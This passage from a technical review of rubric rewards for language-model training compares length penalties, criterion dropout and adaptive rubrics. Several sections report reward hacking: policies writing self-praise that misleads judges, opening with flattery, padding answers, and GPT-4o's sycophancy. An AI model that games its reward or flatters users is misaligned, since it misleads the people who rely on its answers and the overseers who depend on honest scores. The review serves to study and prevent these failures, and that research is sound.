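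User approval failed as a proxy in much the same way as a list of facts does. A model can satisfy a rubric by mentioning one more risk, and it can earn a thumbs-up by calling someone's plan brilliant. Flattery is harder to detect from ratings than padding that wastes a reader's time, because flattery may leave the reader happy with a bad decision. OpenAI added the ratings to its other rewards and changed several things at once, so the case is better evidence that approval can push a model in a harmful direction than of how far a model would go if approval were its only reward.

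OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and none of those used for release decisions measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI used people's immediate approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that people enjoyed.

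## Trials of rubrics that include what users want

If a rubric omits what users want, developers can write the missing criteria by hand, penalise faults they have already seen, fit the rubric's weights to users' ratings, learn the rubric from people's choices, or revise it during training. Researchers have tried most of these methods, but they have mainly tested them with model judges, which may rate answers differently from users.

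### Criteria that a judge can apply

"Is concise" is a poor criterion, because a judge can't tell how short is short enough and will fall back on its own habits. The rubric-writing instructions in *Chasing the Tail* ban "the response must be accurate" for the same reason, and require criteria to be specific, objective and answerable with yes or no. Here are some invented criteria of that kind for the question about taking ibuprofen with food:

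| What the user wants | Vague criterion | Criterion a judge can apply | How a policy could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity relative to the question | "Is concise" | "Uses no more than 80 words" | Leave out a warning |
| A direct answer first | "Is direct" | "The first sentence states whether to take it with food" | Open with a confident answer when the right one depends on the user |
| No unrequested material | "Stays on topic" | "Every sentence answers the question or could change what the user does" | Attach a far-fetched decision to each extra fact |
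| Advice that is easy to act on | "Is practical" | "Says what to do if the stomach hurts" | Invent steps the user doesn't need |

Training on a rubric doesn't have to make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts that each contained several instructions, using criteria that experts had derived from those instructions. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts, so the gain in score may be slightly overstated.

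Such prompts can include limits on length and things to leave out, so the rubric already contains much of what the user wants. Someone asking about ibuprofen rarely mentions a word limit, and the developer has to guess. The cheapest guess is a list of general requirements for every question. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested one by training Qwen2.5-7B with and without it and running the results through AlpacaEval:

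| Rubric used in training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Written by people for each question | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |

The human-written rubrics brought no gain after the correction for length. The general requirements lowered the raw win rate by two percentage points but raised the length-corrected rate by slightly more. This benefit was modest, and the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to medical rubrics barely helped. Grading brevity in steps may work better, such as two points for under 80 words and one for under 200, so that a 150-word answer still scores higher than a 300-word one.

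### Penalties for known failures

Some unwanted behaviour only becomes apparent during training. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed", which sometimes misled the judge. The team added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other a complete last sentence.

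The reward is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The check on the last sentence also works as a crude length limit, because an answer that hits the output limit usually breaks off mid-sentence and scores 0.

The team reports that the two criteria solved the problem and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned without them, but it gives no figures. The full method raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, but it also included a better judge, whose agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewarding answers for the fraction of criteria they met, instead of only when they met all of them, gave 53.6%. That comparison favours the all-or-nothing reward, because the test also counts only answers that meet every criterion.

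Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined answers with suspiciously high rewards from early runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B and sorted the tricks the model had used into types. They then built a filter for two of them: praise of the user's question at the start of an answer, and praise of the answer itself. Any answer the filter flags scores zero, however good the rest is. They say the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they don't measure its effect separately. Their average gain of 5.2 points on seven benchmarks is for the whole method.

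The filter covers only the tricks its authors had seen. A response that opens with "That's a great question" scores zero, but one that opens with "What a brilliant plan" gets through, because the filter counts opening praise only when it is aimed at the question. The second kind of flattery was part of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

Huang and colleagues also found that training on one set of criteria can lower performance on another. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points, and training only on instruction following lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They trained in stages to reduce this conflict. Developers who add user-facing criteria should therefore check whether performance on other criteria gets worse.

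### Fitting the weights to users' ratings

Even good criteria need weights. Suppose a developer has satisfaction ratings $S$ for many answers, and the judge's verdict $g_k$ on each criterion. The regression

$$S = b_0 + \sum_k b_k\,g_k + \text{error}$$

estimates how much satisfaction goes with each criterion when the others stay the same, and the developer could use the coefficients $b_k$ as weights. The caregiver survey ran a similar analysis, though on caregivers' own ratings of each quality and not on a judge's verdicts.

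One danger is confounding. In this invented example, a warning raises satisfaction by 0.2 points on every question, but assistants add warnings mostly to serious questions, where people are less satisfied anyway:

| Questions | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4.0 (80 answers) | 4.2 (20 answers) |
| Serious | 3.0 (20 answers) | 3.2 (80 answers) |
| All | 3.8 | 3.4 |

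A regression that left out the type of question would give warnings a weight of −0.4, and training would then remove the warnings. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this mistake. Adding or removing the warning at random would be better still, because it also deals with causes that nobody recorded.

Correlated criteria cause a different problem, which is that their weights are hard to estimate separately. If answers that give a clear next step nearly always put the main point first as well, the data contain few answers that do only one of these. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation ($1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$). Two criteria whose true weights are both 0.3 could easily be estimated at 0.6 and 0.

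The regression would still predict satisfaction well on ordinary answers, because the two weights add up to the right total. But a policy can learn to meet one criterion without the other, and it will learn to meet only the one with the inflated weight if that one is easier. Accurate predictions on existing answers therefore don't guarantee that the weights are safe to train on.

The ratings may also be part of the problem. A regression on the customer-service ratings that Bodhwani and colleagues collected would give little weight to completing the task.

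Another method finds the weights that are consistent with a person's choices. If the person prefers the first of two answers, and $x$ is the first answer's score on each criterion minus the second's, the weights $w$ must satisfy $w \cdot x > 0$, so each choice rules out some weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried this on 80 raters, using one to eight choices from each, and found that some raters' choices fit no set of weights.

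Even a careful user's choices can fail to fit any single rubric. Someone might choose a more complete answer over a clearer one when asking about a tax form, but do the opposite when asking about a child's fever. If the differences in completeness and clarity are the same size in both cases, no single rubric fits both choices, because completeness must outweigh clarity in the first case but not in the second. A separate rubric for each kind of question would fit them.

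Developers can also weight criteria by how well they separate good answers from bad ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, where the chance of meeting a criterion depends on the answer's quality $\theta$. In its standard form this is

$$P(\text{met}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates answers. The method suits criteria that all indicate the same underlying quality. Brevity and completeness often pull in opposite directions, so a model with one quality scale is poorly suited to a rubric that needs both.

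### Learning the rubric from preferences

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system that learns both to write rubrics and to apply them. It consists of two models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric for a question, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. The reward depends mainly on whether the pick matches a recorded preference. The team trains the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then the reverse, because if both trained at once, each would have to adapt to a model that kept changing. Rubric-ARM's average accuracy on ten sets of test pairs was 74.8%, compared with 58.9% for the same kind of system without the training.

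*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single answers, which makes it easier to use as a reward. To avoid ties, it replaces the judge's yes-or-no verdict on each criterion with the probability the judge gives "true" minus the probability it gives "false". Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, give a score of 0.4. The rubric writer also loses reward for long or repetitive rubrics.

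Jiang and colleagues used several rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B and compared the results on AlpacaEval:

| Reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| RM-R1, a judge that reasons before deciding | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| The method from *AdvancedIF* | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| Rubric-ARROW | 50.9% | 49.3% |

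About three-quarters of the gain from Rubric-ARROW remains after correcting for length, whereas none of the gain from human-written rubrics remained in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues. The two teams report different scores for the same base model, so results can be safely compared only within each experiment, but this is still good evidence that a learned rubric can reward more than length. The ordinary reward model also did fairly well, so some of the gain may come from the preference data.

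A rubric learned this way can only be as good as the preferences. People who compare two answers tend to like the longer one, and training rewards the rubric writer for any criterion that predicts their choice, whether or not it makes an answer more useful. The preferences may also come from AI. The datasets used in Rubric-ARM's first training stage include UltraFeedback, which consists of AI feedback.

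Learned rubrics may also work less well with a different judge. When another team paired the two rubric writers with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge picked the preferred answer 68.5% of the time using Rubric-ARM's rubrics and 63.9% using Rubric-ARROW's. It reached 70.1% using rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without any such training. Gemini may write better rubrics, or the learned rubrics may depend on the judges they were trained with.

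### One user's history as a rubric

Pooling many people's preferences hides how they differ. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, predict what a particular person will think of an answer. They used 6,474 assistant replies that 90 Chinese-speaking users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study.

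For each user, a language model compares replies the person rated 3 with those they rated 4 to find what makes a reply acceptable to them. It then compares the 4s with the 5s to find what makes a reply excellent. The judge uses these notes as a personal rubric for a different kind of task, for example judging a travel plan from what the user thought of recipes and gifts.

| Method of predicting the rating | Rank correlation with the user's rating | Detection of dissatisfied users (F1) |
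|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric or examples | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Judge with a rubric for the task | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| User's own rating of a similar past reply | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the personal rubric | 0.37 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of dissatisfied replies that the method finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The personal rubric did best on both measures, and the generic task rubric was almost useless for predicting ratings.

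However, reusing a user's old rating gave nearly the same correlation without reading the new reply. Much of that correlation probably arises because some people rate generously and others harshly. Knowing this helps predict ratings across many users, but it doesn't help rank several answers to one user's question, which GRPO requires. The personal rubric was better at detecting dissatisfied users, which suggests that it also captures something about the replies, but the evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.37 implies.

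Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to compare models before recruiting users, not as a replacement for users. A model trained on it could learn to give each person what they already like. For someone who prefers short answers, it might omit a warning they didn't know they needed.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can't cover everything a policy will do. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth nine points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds a remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid also gets full marks, though nobody asked about it.

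At each training step, the OnlineRubrics method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria. About eight criteria per question remain after it removes duplicates. Some of them concern padding, for example "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

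They also prove that the error in the direction of each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that users care about lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the added criteria and their weights are right, so it doesn't apply if o3-mini adds criteria that users don't want.

On AlpacaEval, the two versions of OnlineRubrics had raw win rates of 54.0% and 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for human-written rubrics alone. Their length-controlled win rates were 31.5% and 30.4%, compared with 30.3% for the list of general requirements. Controlling for length therefore removes most of their advantage over that list.

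In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to train an assistant that searches the web and writes reports. A language model adds criteria that reward useful discoveries and penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. Without these evolving criteria, average scores were up to two points lower.

To save money, the system keeps only the added criteria on which the current answers differ most. This suits GRPO, but if every answer contains padding, the system will discard a criterion against padding when users most need it.

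The model's average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3% after it was trained on long reports, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were brief.

*Chasing the Tail* revises rubrics before training and focuses on distinguishing excellent answers from good ones. In theory, training favours the answers the reward ranks highest, so mistakes about the best answers cause nearly all the harm. If $u$ is an answer's rank from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal policy produces answers in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers make up 63% of its output and the bottom half less than 1%.

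The method gives GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a question and has it refine the rubric to separate them, then repeats this with other strong answers. In medicine, the policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, over-optimisation also began much later with the refined rubrics.

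The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, to rule out any mismatch between the two. The win rates therefore show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, not users'. The initial instructions also favour completeness, telling the model to consider "all the elements you would want to include to create a perfect response", along with supporting details. The weights do depend partly on how frustrated a user would be if an item were missing, but GPT-4.1 guesses the level of frustration.

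The refinements didn't correct this imbalance. In health, the most common kind of refinement (16.7%) required answers to state or justify something explicitly. Removing redundant criteria accounted for 4.4% of refinements, and communication quality or tone for 0.5%.

Adding criteria also reduces the weight of the existing ones. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, each counts for a tenth of the score, and adding eight more reduces that to an eighteenth. This could weaken an important safety criterion without anyone deciding to do so. *AMARIS* (2026) guards against this by separating a fixed set of anchor criteria, which the revising model can't change, from an adaptive set. It also caps the total reward and keeps the rubric as small as possible.

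### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for loopholes in a rubric before a policy can find them. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes a seriously flawed answer meant to get full marks. A judge checks that it gets full marks, and a second judge checks that the flaw really makes the answer worse. Another model then repairs the rubric, and the system accepts the repair only if the bad answer loses marks and the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs up to seven times.

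In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the location too. Each criterion in a repaired rubric must test one thing, contain the facts needed to check it and not overlap with the others. These requirements should also reduce the partial-credit errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found in judges.

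On nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy at picking the preferred answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 74.0% with rubrics made using the method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics. The repairs helped less when the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the rubric, with accuracy at 72.8%. RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training.

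This system should find attacks such as padding a complete answer, which still gets full marks under a rubric that lists facts. But the second judge has to rate the padded answer as substantially worse. If that judge favours long answers, padded answers will still get full marks.

### Who judged the results

Only two of these methods were checked against ratings or choices from the particular people they were meant to represent, and neither involved training an assistant on the result.

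| Method | Source of the criteria or weights | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rubrics (Wang and colleagues) | One user's past ratings | The same user's other ratings |
| Weights from choices (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*) | One rater's choices | The same rater's other choices |
| Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW | Recorded preferences | Recorded preferences and model judges |
| Penalties in *AdvancedIF* | Faults seen in training | A model judge with human-written rubrics |
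| OnlineRubrics | People's rubrics, extended by a model | Mostly model judges |
| *DR Tulu* | A model with search results | Mostly rubric benchmarks |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 and expert-written rubrics |
| RubricArmor | Models attacking and repairing rubrics | Recorded preferences and training benchmarks |

The missing experiment would train one policy on an ordinary rubric and another on a user-facing one, then give both policies' answers to people with real questions. Huang and colleagues did collect human feedback on their models' answers, and report that standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect it.

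### A rewritten rubric

On the ibuprofen question, the short reply (take it with food or milk, stop if the stomach hurts, ask a pharmacist about other medicines) met four of the twelve original items, and the 500-word reply met eleven. A third reply adds one sentence to the short one: "Check first if you have had a stomach ulcer, have kidney disease, take blood thinners or are pregnant." It meets eight items and is still well under 80 words.

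The simplest change is to add a criterion for staying under 80 words and keep everything else the same. Each original item is worth one point.

| Points for brevity | Short reply | Short reply with warnings | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | **92%** |
| 2 | 43% | 71% | **79%** |
| 4 | 50% | **75%** | 69% |
| 8 | 60% | **80%** | 55% |

A short reply outscores a long one when its points for brevity exceed the long reply's lead on everything else. The short reply with warnings is three points behind, so brevity must be worth more than three points, or a fifth of the total, for it to win. If brevity is worth more than seven points, even the short reply without warnings beats the long one that includes them.

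A better rewrite also changes the other criteria. This version makes the warnings compulsory, drops items that wouldn't affect what the user does and gives most of the weight to the question asked:

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Short reply with warnings | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to check first in case of ulcers, kidney disease, blood thinners or pregnancy | Required | Fails | Passes | Passes |
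| First sentence answers the question | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says to stop if the stomach hurts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses no more than 80 words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score out of 11** | | **0** | **10** | **9** |

The short reply with warnings now comes first as long as brevity is worth more than one point, or a tenth of the total. If the long reply opened with a paragraph on how ibuprofen works, it would lose four points and come second even without a criterion for brevity.

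The exact weight matters less than before, because any weight between one and nine points ranks these replies sensibly. Above nine, a reply that listed the warnings but never answered the question would beat the long one.

The rewrite also exposes a weakness in the short reply that the user preferred, which mentions other medicines but not ulcers, kidney disease or pregnancy. A pharmacist should decide whether those warnings are compulsory, but a rubric that required all twelve original items would bring back the long answer.

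### Keeping the safety information

The most serious objection to brevity criteria is that they will make models omit information users need, as happened in *Remembered as Brief* when models answered a user who liked short answers. Style criteria can also outweigh accuracy. In a case Jiang and colleagues describe, a rubric for a question about birding and bird watching rewarded conciseness, organisation and a neutral tone. An inaccurate answer met most of the criteria and won, even though the judge had detected the inaccuracy.

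Required criteria are the natural solution, because a response can't make up for failing one by being brief. Huang and colleagues' veto for self-praise works this way, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also handles critical faults, such as endless repetition, separately from ordinary criteria. The weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used does not prevent brevity from offsetting a failure.

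A required criterion should name the risk, because a stock disclaimer can satisfy a general one (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). Splitting the ibuprofen warning into four requirements is also safer, since judges often count a requirement as met when only part of it is.

But every extra requirement is another chance to reject a good answer by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each requirement, and the errors are independent, four requirements will reject about 19% of them. If all sixteen answers in a group score zero, GRPO gets no training signal from that question. Both problems are reasons to keep the list of requirements short and check it with a good judge.

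The length limit should also depend on the question. Eighty words is plenty to answer a question about taking ibuprofen with food, but not one about stopping a blood thinner before surgery. A developer could have a clinician write the shortest reply that meets every requirement, then set the limit somewhat above its length. If a language model wrote that reply instead, its wordiness would raise the limit.

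The right reply to some messages depends on something the user hasn't said. A fever is much more urgent in a baby a few weeks old than in one who is nearly a year old, so a criterion for "My baby has a fever" could require the reply to ask the baby's age and say at what age a fever needs urgent care. A reply can do both in two sentences.

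## Trials of length penalties, criterion dropout and early stopping

Developers can also keep the rubric's wording and change how training uses the score, by penalising long responses, leaving out part of the rubric at each step, or stopping training earlier. These methods take less work than rewriting thousands of rubrics, but they can fix only so much because they don't require anyone to work out what users want.

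### Charging for length

Let $R$ be an answer's rubric score, $\ell$ its length and $\gamma$ the price of each unit of length. The common penalties take four forms:

| Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|
| Linear | $R-\gamma\,\ell$ |
| Above a threshold $T$ | $R-\gamma\max(0,\;\ell-T)$ |
| Relative to other answers to the same question | $R-\gamma\,(\ell-\bar\ell)/\sigma$ |
| Only for answers that pass a quality bar $q$ | $R-\gamma\,\ell$ if $R\ge q$, otherwise $R$ |

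Here $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of length among the answers to one question.

A linear length penalty subtracts the same amount for every word on every question. Under the original twelve-item ibuprofen rubric, a 60-word reply with warnings scores 0.67 and the 500-word reply scores 0.92. The long reply leads by 0.25 but uses 440 more words, so any penalty above about 0.06 per 100 words ranks the short one first. Suppose that on a question about how to stop taking a blood thinner before surgery, a 300-word reply scores 0.90 and a 60-word reply that omits half the instructions scores 0.50. Any penalty above 0.17 per 100 words then ranks the incomplete reply first. Penalties between 0.06 and 0.17 work for both questions, but across thousands of questions there may be no single penalty that works for all of them.

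A length penalty that applies only above a threshold doesn't penalise the words a complete answer needs, provided the developer sets the threshold high enough for the question. Goel and colleagues used a hard threshold, capping research plans at 750 words.

The relative penalty is more similar to the linear one than it looks. GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, so subtracting the average length changes nothing. Dividing by $\sigma$ does matter, because the longest answer then gets about the same penalty in a group that runs from 50 to 60 words as in one that runs from 50 to 600. The model is therefore pushed to shorten its answers just as strongly when they are all already brief.

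A quality bar stops the policy from earning credit for short, bad answers. But in the form shown, the length penalty applies only to answers above the bar, so a long answer just below it can score higher than a better, equally long one just above it. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for brevity, given only to answers above the bar, removes that problem.

The size of the length penalty coefficient $\gamma$ matters less once the policy has learned to answer a question well. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all sixteen answers get the same rubric score, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales those differences to the same size however small $\gamma$ is.

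### A rubric that made reasoning longer

Some of the clearest evidence that a rubric can need a length penalty comes from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to listen to a sound clip, reason about it and answer a multiple-choice question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five criteria for the reasoning on each clip, judged the results, and proposed new criteria during training. The reward was

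$$0.9A + 0.1F + 0.5S + 0.15\left(1-\frac{\ell}{256}\right),$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer, $F$ is 1 for the right format, $S$ is the rubric score and $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens.

If the five criteria carry equal weight, meeting one more adds 0.1 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for about 170 extra tokens. A correct answer adds 0.9, while using the full 1,024-token limit subtracts 0.6. Giving up a correct answer for a shorter response therefore never increases the reward.

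When Yu and colleagues removed the length term, the reasoning grew longer and more erratic until its length surged, bounded only by the token limit. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing. With all four reward terms, its length stayed steady. The shrinkage in the accuracy-and-format run suggests that the rubric caused the growth, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

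The reasoning grew longer even though every initial rubric had a criterion for focus and efficiency. One reason may be that the system discards any criterion that all eight answers in a group meet or all eight fail. In one detailed example, the focus criterion is among those discarded. A length penalty still works in such cases because eight answers rarely have exactly the same length.

The best size for the penalty is less clear. These are the accuracies on three tests of audio understanding:

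| Weight on the length term | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 68.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a penalty weight of 0.20 compresses the reasoning too much. But a weight of 0.05 also did slightly worse than no penalty, which their account doesn't predict, and differences of about a point between single runs could be due to chance. Users of such a system need only the final choice, so long reasoning takes computing time but doesn't give them more to read.

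### Penalties that cut too much

Stronger evidence of harm comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether shorter answers are still right. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained two small reasoning models with several length penalties. The linear penalty gave correct answers a reward of $1-\gamma\ell$ and incorrect answers zero. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong students.

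| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty relative to other correct answers | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The linear penalty cut GSM8K solutions to about a fifth of their length without a penalty and lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, to below the model's starting accuracy. The run without a penalty used a slightly different training algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact. The relative penalty shortened solutions by more than a third while barely reducing accuracy.

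Peng and colleagues blame two faults in the linear penalty. One is that incorrect answers distort the comparison of lengths. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct and the correct ones have average length $\bar\ell_C$, a correct answer's lead over the group is

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)-\gamma\left(\ell-\frac{n}{G}\,\bar\ell_C\right).$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 400 tokens. The formula compares each correct answer's length with 100 tokens, so a correct answer of 300 tokens counts as 200 too long even though it is shorter than the average correct answer. This low reference length doesn't change the order of the correct answers, but it shrinks their lead over the wrong ones.

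The other fault is that a single penalty rate can't suit both easy and hard problems. Peng and colleagues worry mainly about hard problems, which need long solutions, but in their results the linear penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest test, where it removed the most text. The pattern was similar for the other model, whose accuracy fell by ten points on GSM8K and by about three on the harder AIME.

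One alternative compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length penalty by the share of answers that are correct. When 4 of 16 answers are correct, the penalty is at a quarter of its full strength, and it grows as the policy improves.

A developer could adapt this penalty to rubrics by treating an answer as correct if it meets every required criterion. For a question about ibuprofen, the penalty would stay weak until most answers included the essential warnings. The experiments don't test this version. It would need an accurate judge, because the penalty would reach full strength too soon if the judge passed vague warnings. It also couldn't stop the model from dropping a necessary fact that the rubric doesn't mention.

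### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* addresses a different weakness. The same criteria earn the same credit at every training step, so once a policy learns a shortcut for meeting a common criterion such as "well-organized", training reinforces the shortcut on every question whose rubric includes that criterion.

To measure the damage, the researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on new questions from HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, for science. GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

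In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 percentage points to as much as 44. In science, the reference judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The researchers acknowledge that a reference judge could bend the curve if it grew stricter as the answers changed style. A judge that was always too strict would only lower the whole curve. In science, every late answer from the ordinary run reached the output limit, so cut-off answers may also account for some of the fall, though the researchers did not test how much.

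Their remedy removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each step, always leaving at least three. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k},$$

with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ as before. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

Within a training step, all answers to a question are scored on the same selection of criteria, or mask, so identical answers always tie. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and two identical answers meet only the first three. If each answer had its own mask, one might be scored on criteria 1 to 3 and get 100%, while the other was scored on criteria 4 to 6 and got zero. Training would then both encourage and discourage the same text.

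Averaged over many masks, dropout doesn't change which answers the rubric favours. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's expected lead over its group is simply $(1-f)$ times what it would be under the full rubric. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Take two answers that each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria gone, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is 4 or nothing, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. They offer this as an intuition, not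 an established mechanism.

The same algebra shows that criterion dropout can't reward brevity if no criterion covers it, because every subset of the criteria will omit it too.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria contain nearly the same requirement. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similarly worded criteria before training and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time.

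One of the medical rubrics, for a question about the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow (a partial dislocation), shows why this is useful. Three of the sixteen criteria concern the upper age limit, and one of those requires a separate section with that title. Another requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and another requires a numbered list of anatomical factors. Two others call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range. Block dropout stops the three age-limit criteria from substituting for one another, but the policy still earns credit for the pointless section and list whenever the criteria requiring them remain. A developer would have to delete those criteria to prevent this.

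### Gains from dropout

The table gives the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun. The last column gives the further change from dropping criteria in blocks instead of individually, with half dropped in both cases.

| Subject and model | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Further change with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
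| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

No dropout setting did worse than ordinary training here, and the score on the training questions hardly changed. However, the researchers repeated only one dropout setting, 50% in medicine with the 4B model. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The 2.8-point gain from blocks in that row is measured against the second, weaker run, and neither of the two block runs beat the first. The other medical gains, all 2 points or less, are therefore weak evidence individually. The science gains of 6 to 7 points with the 8B model are more convincing, though nobody has repeated those runs.

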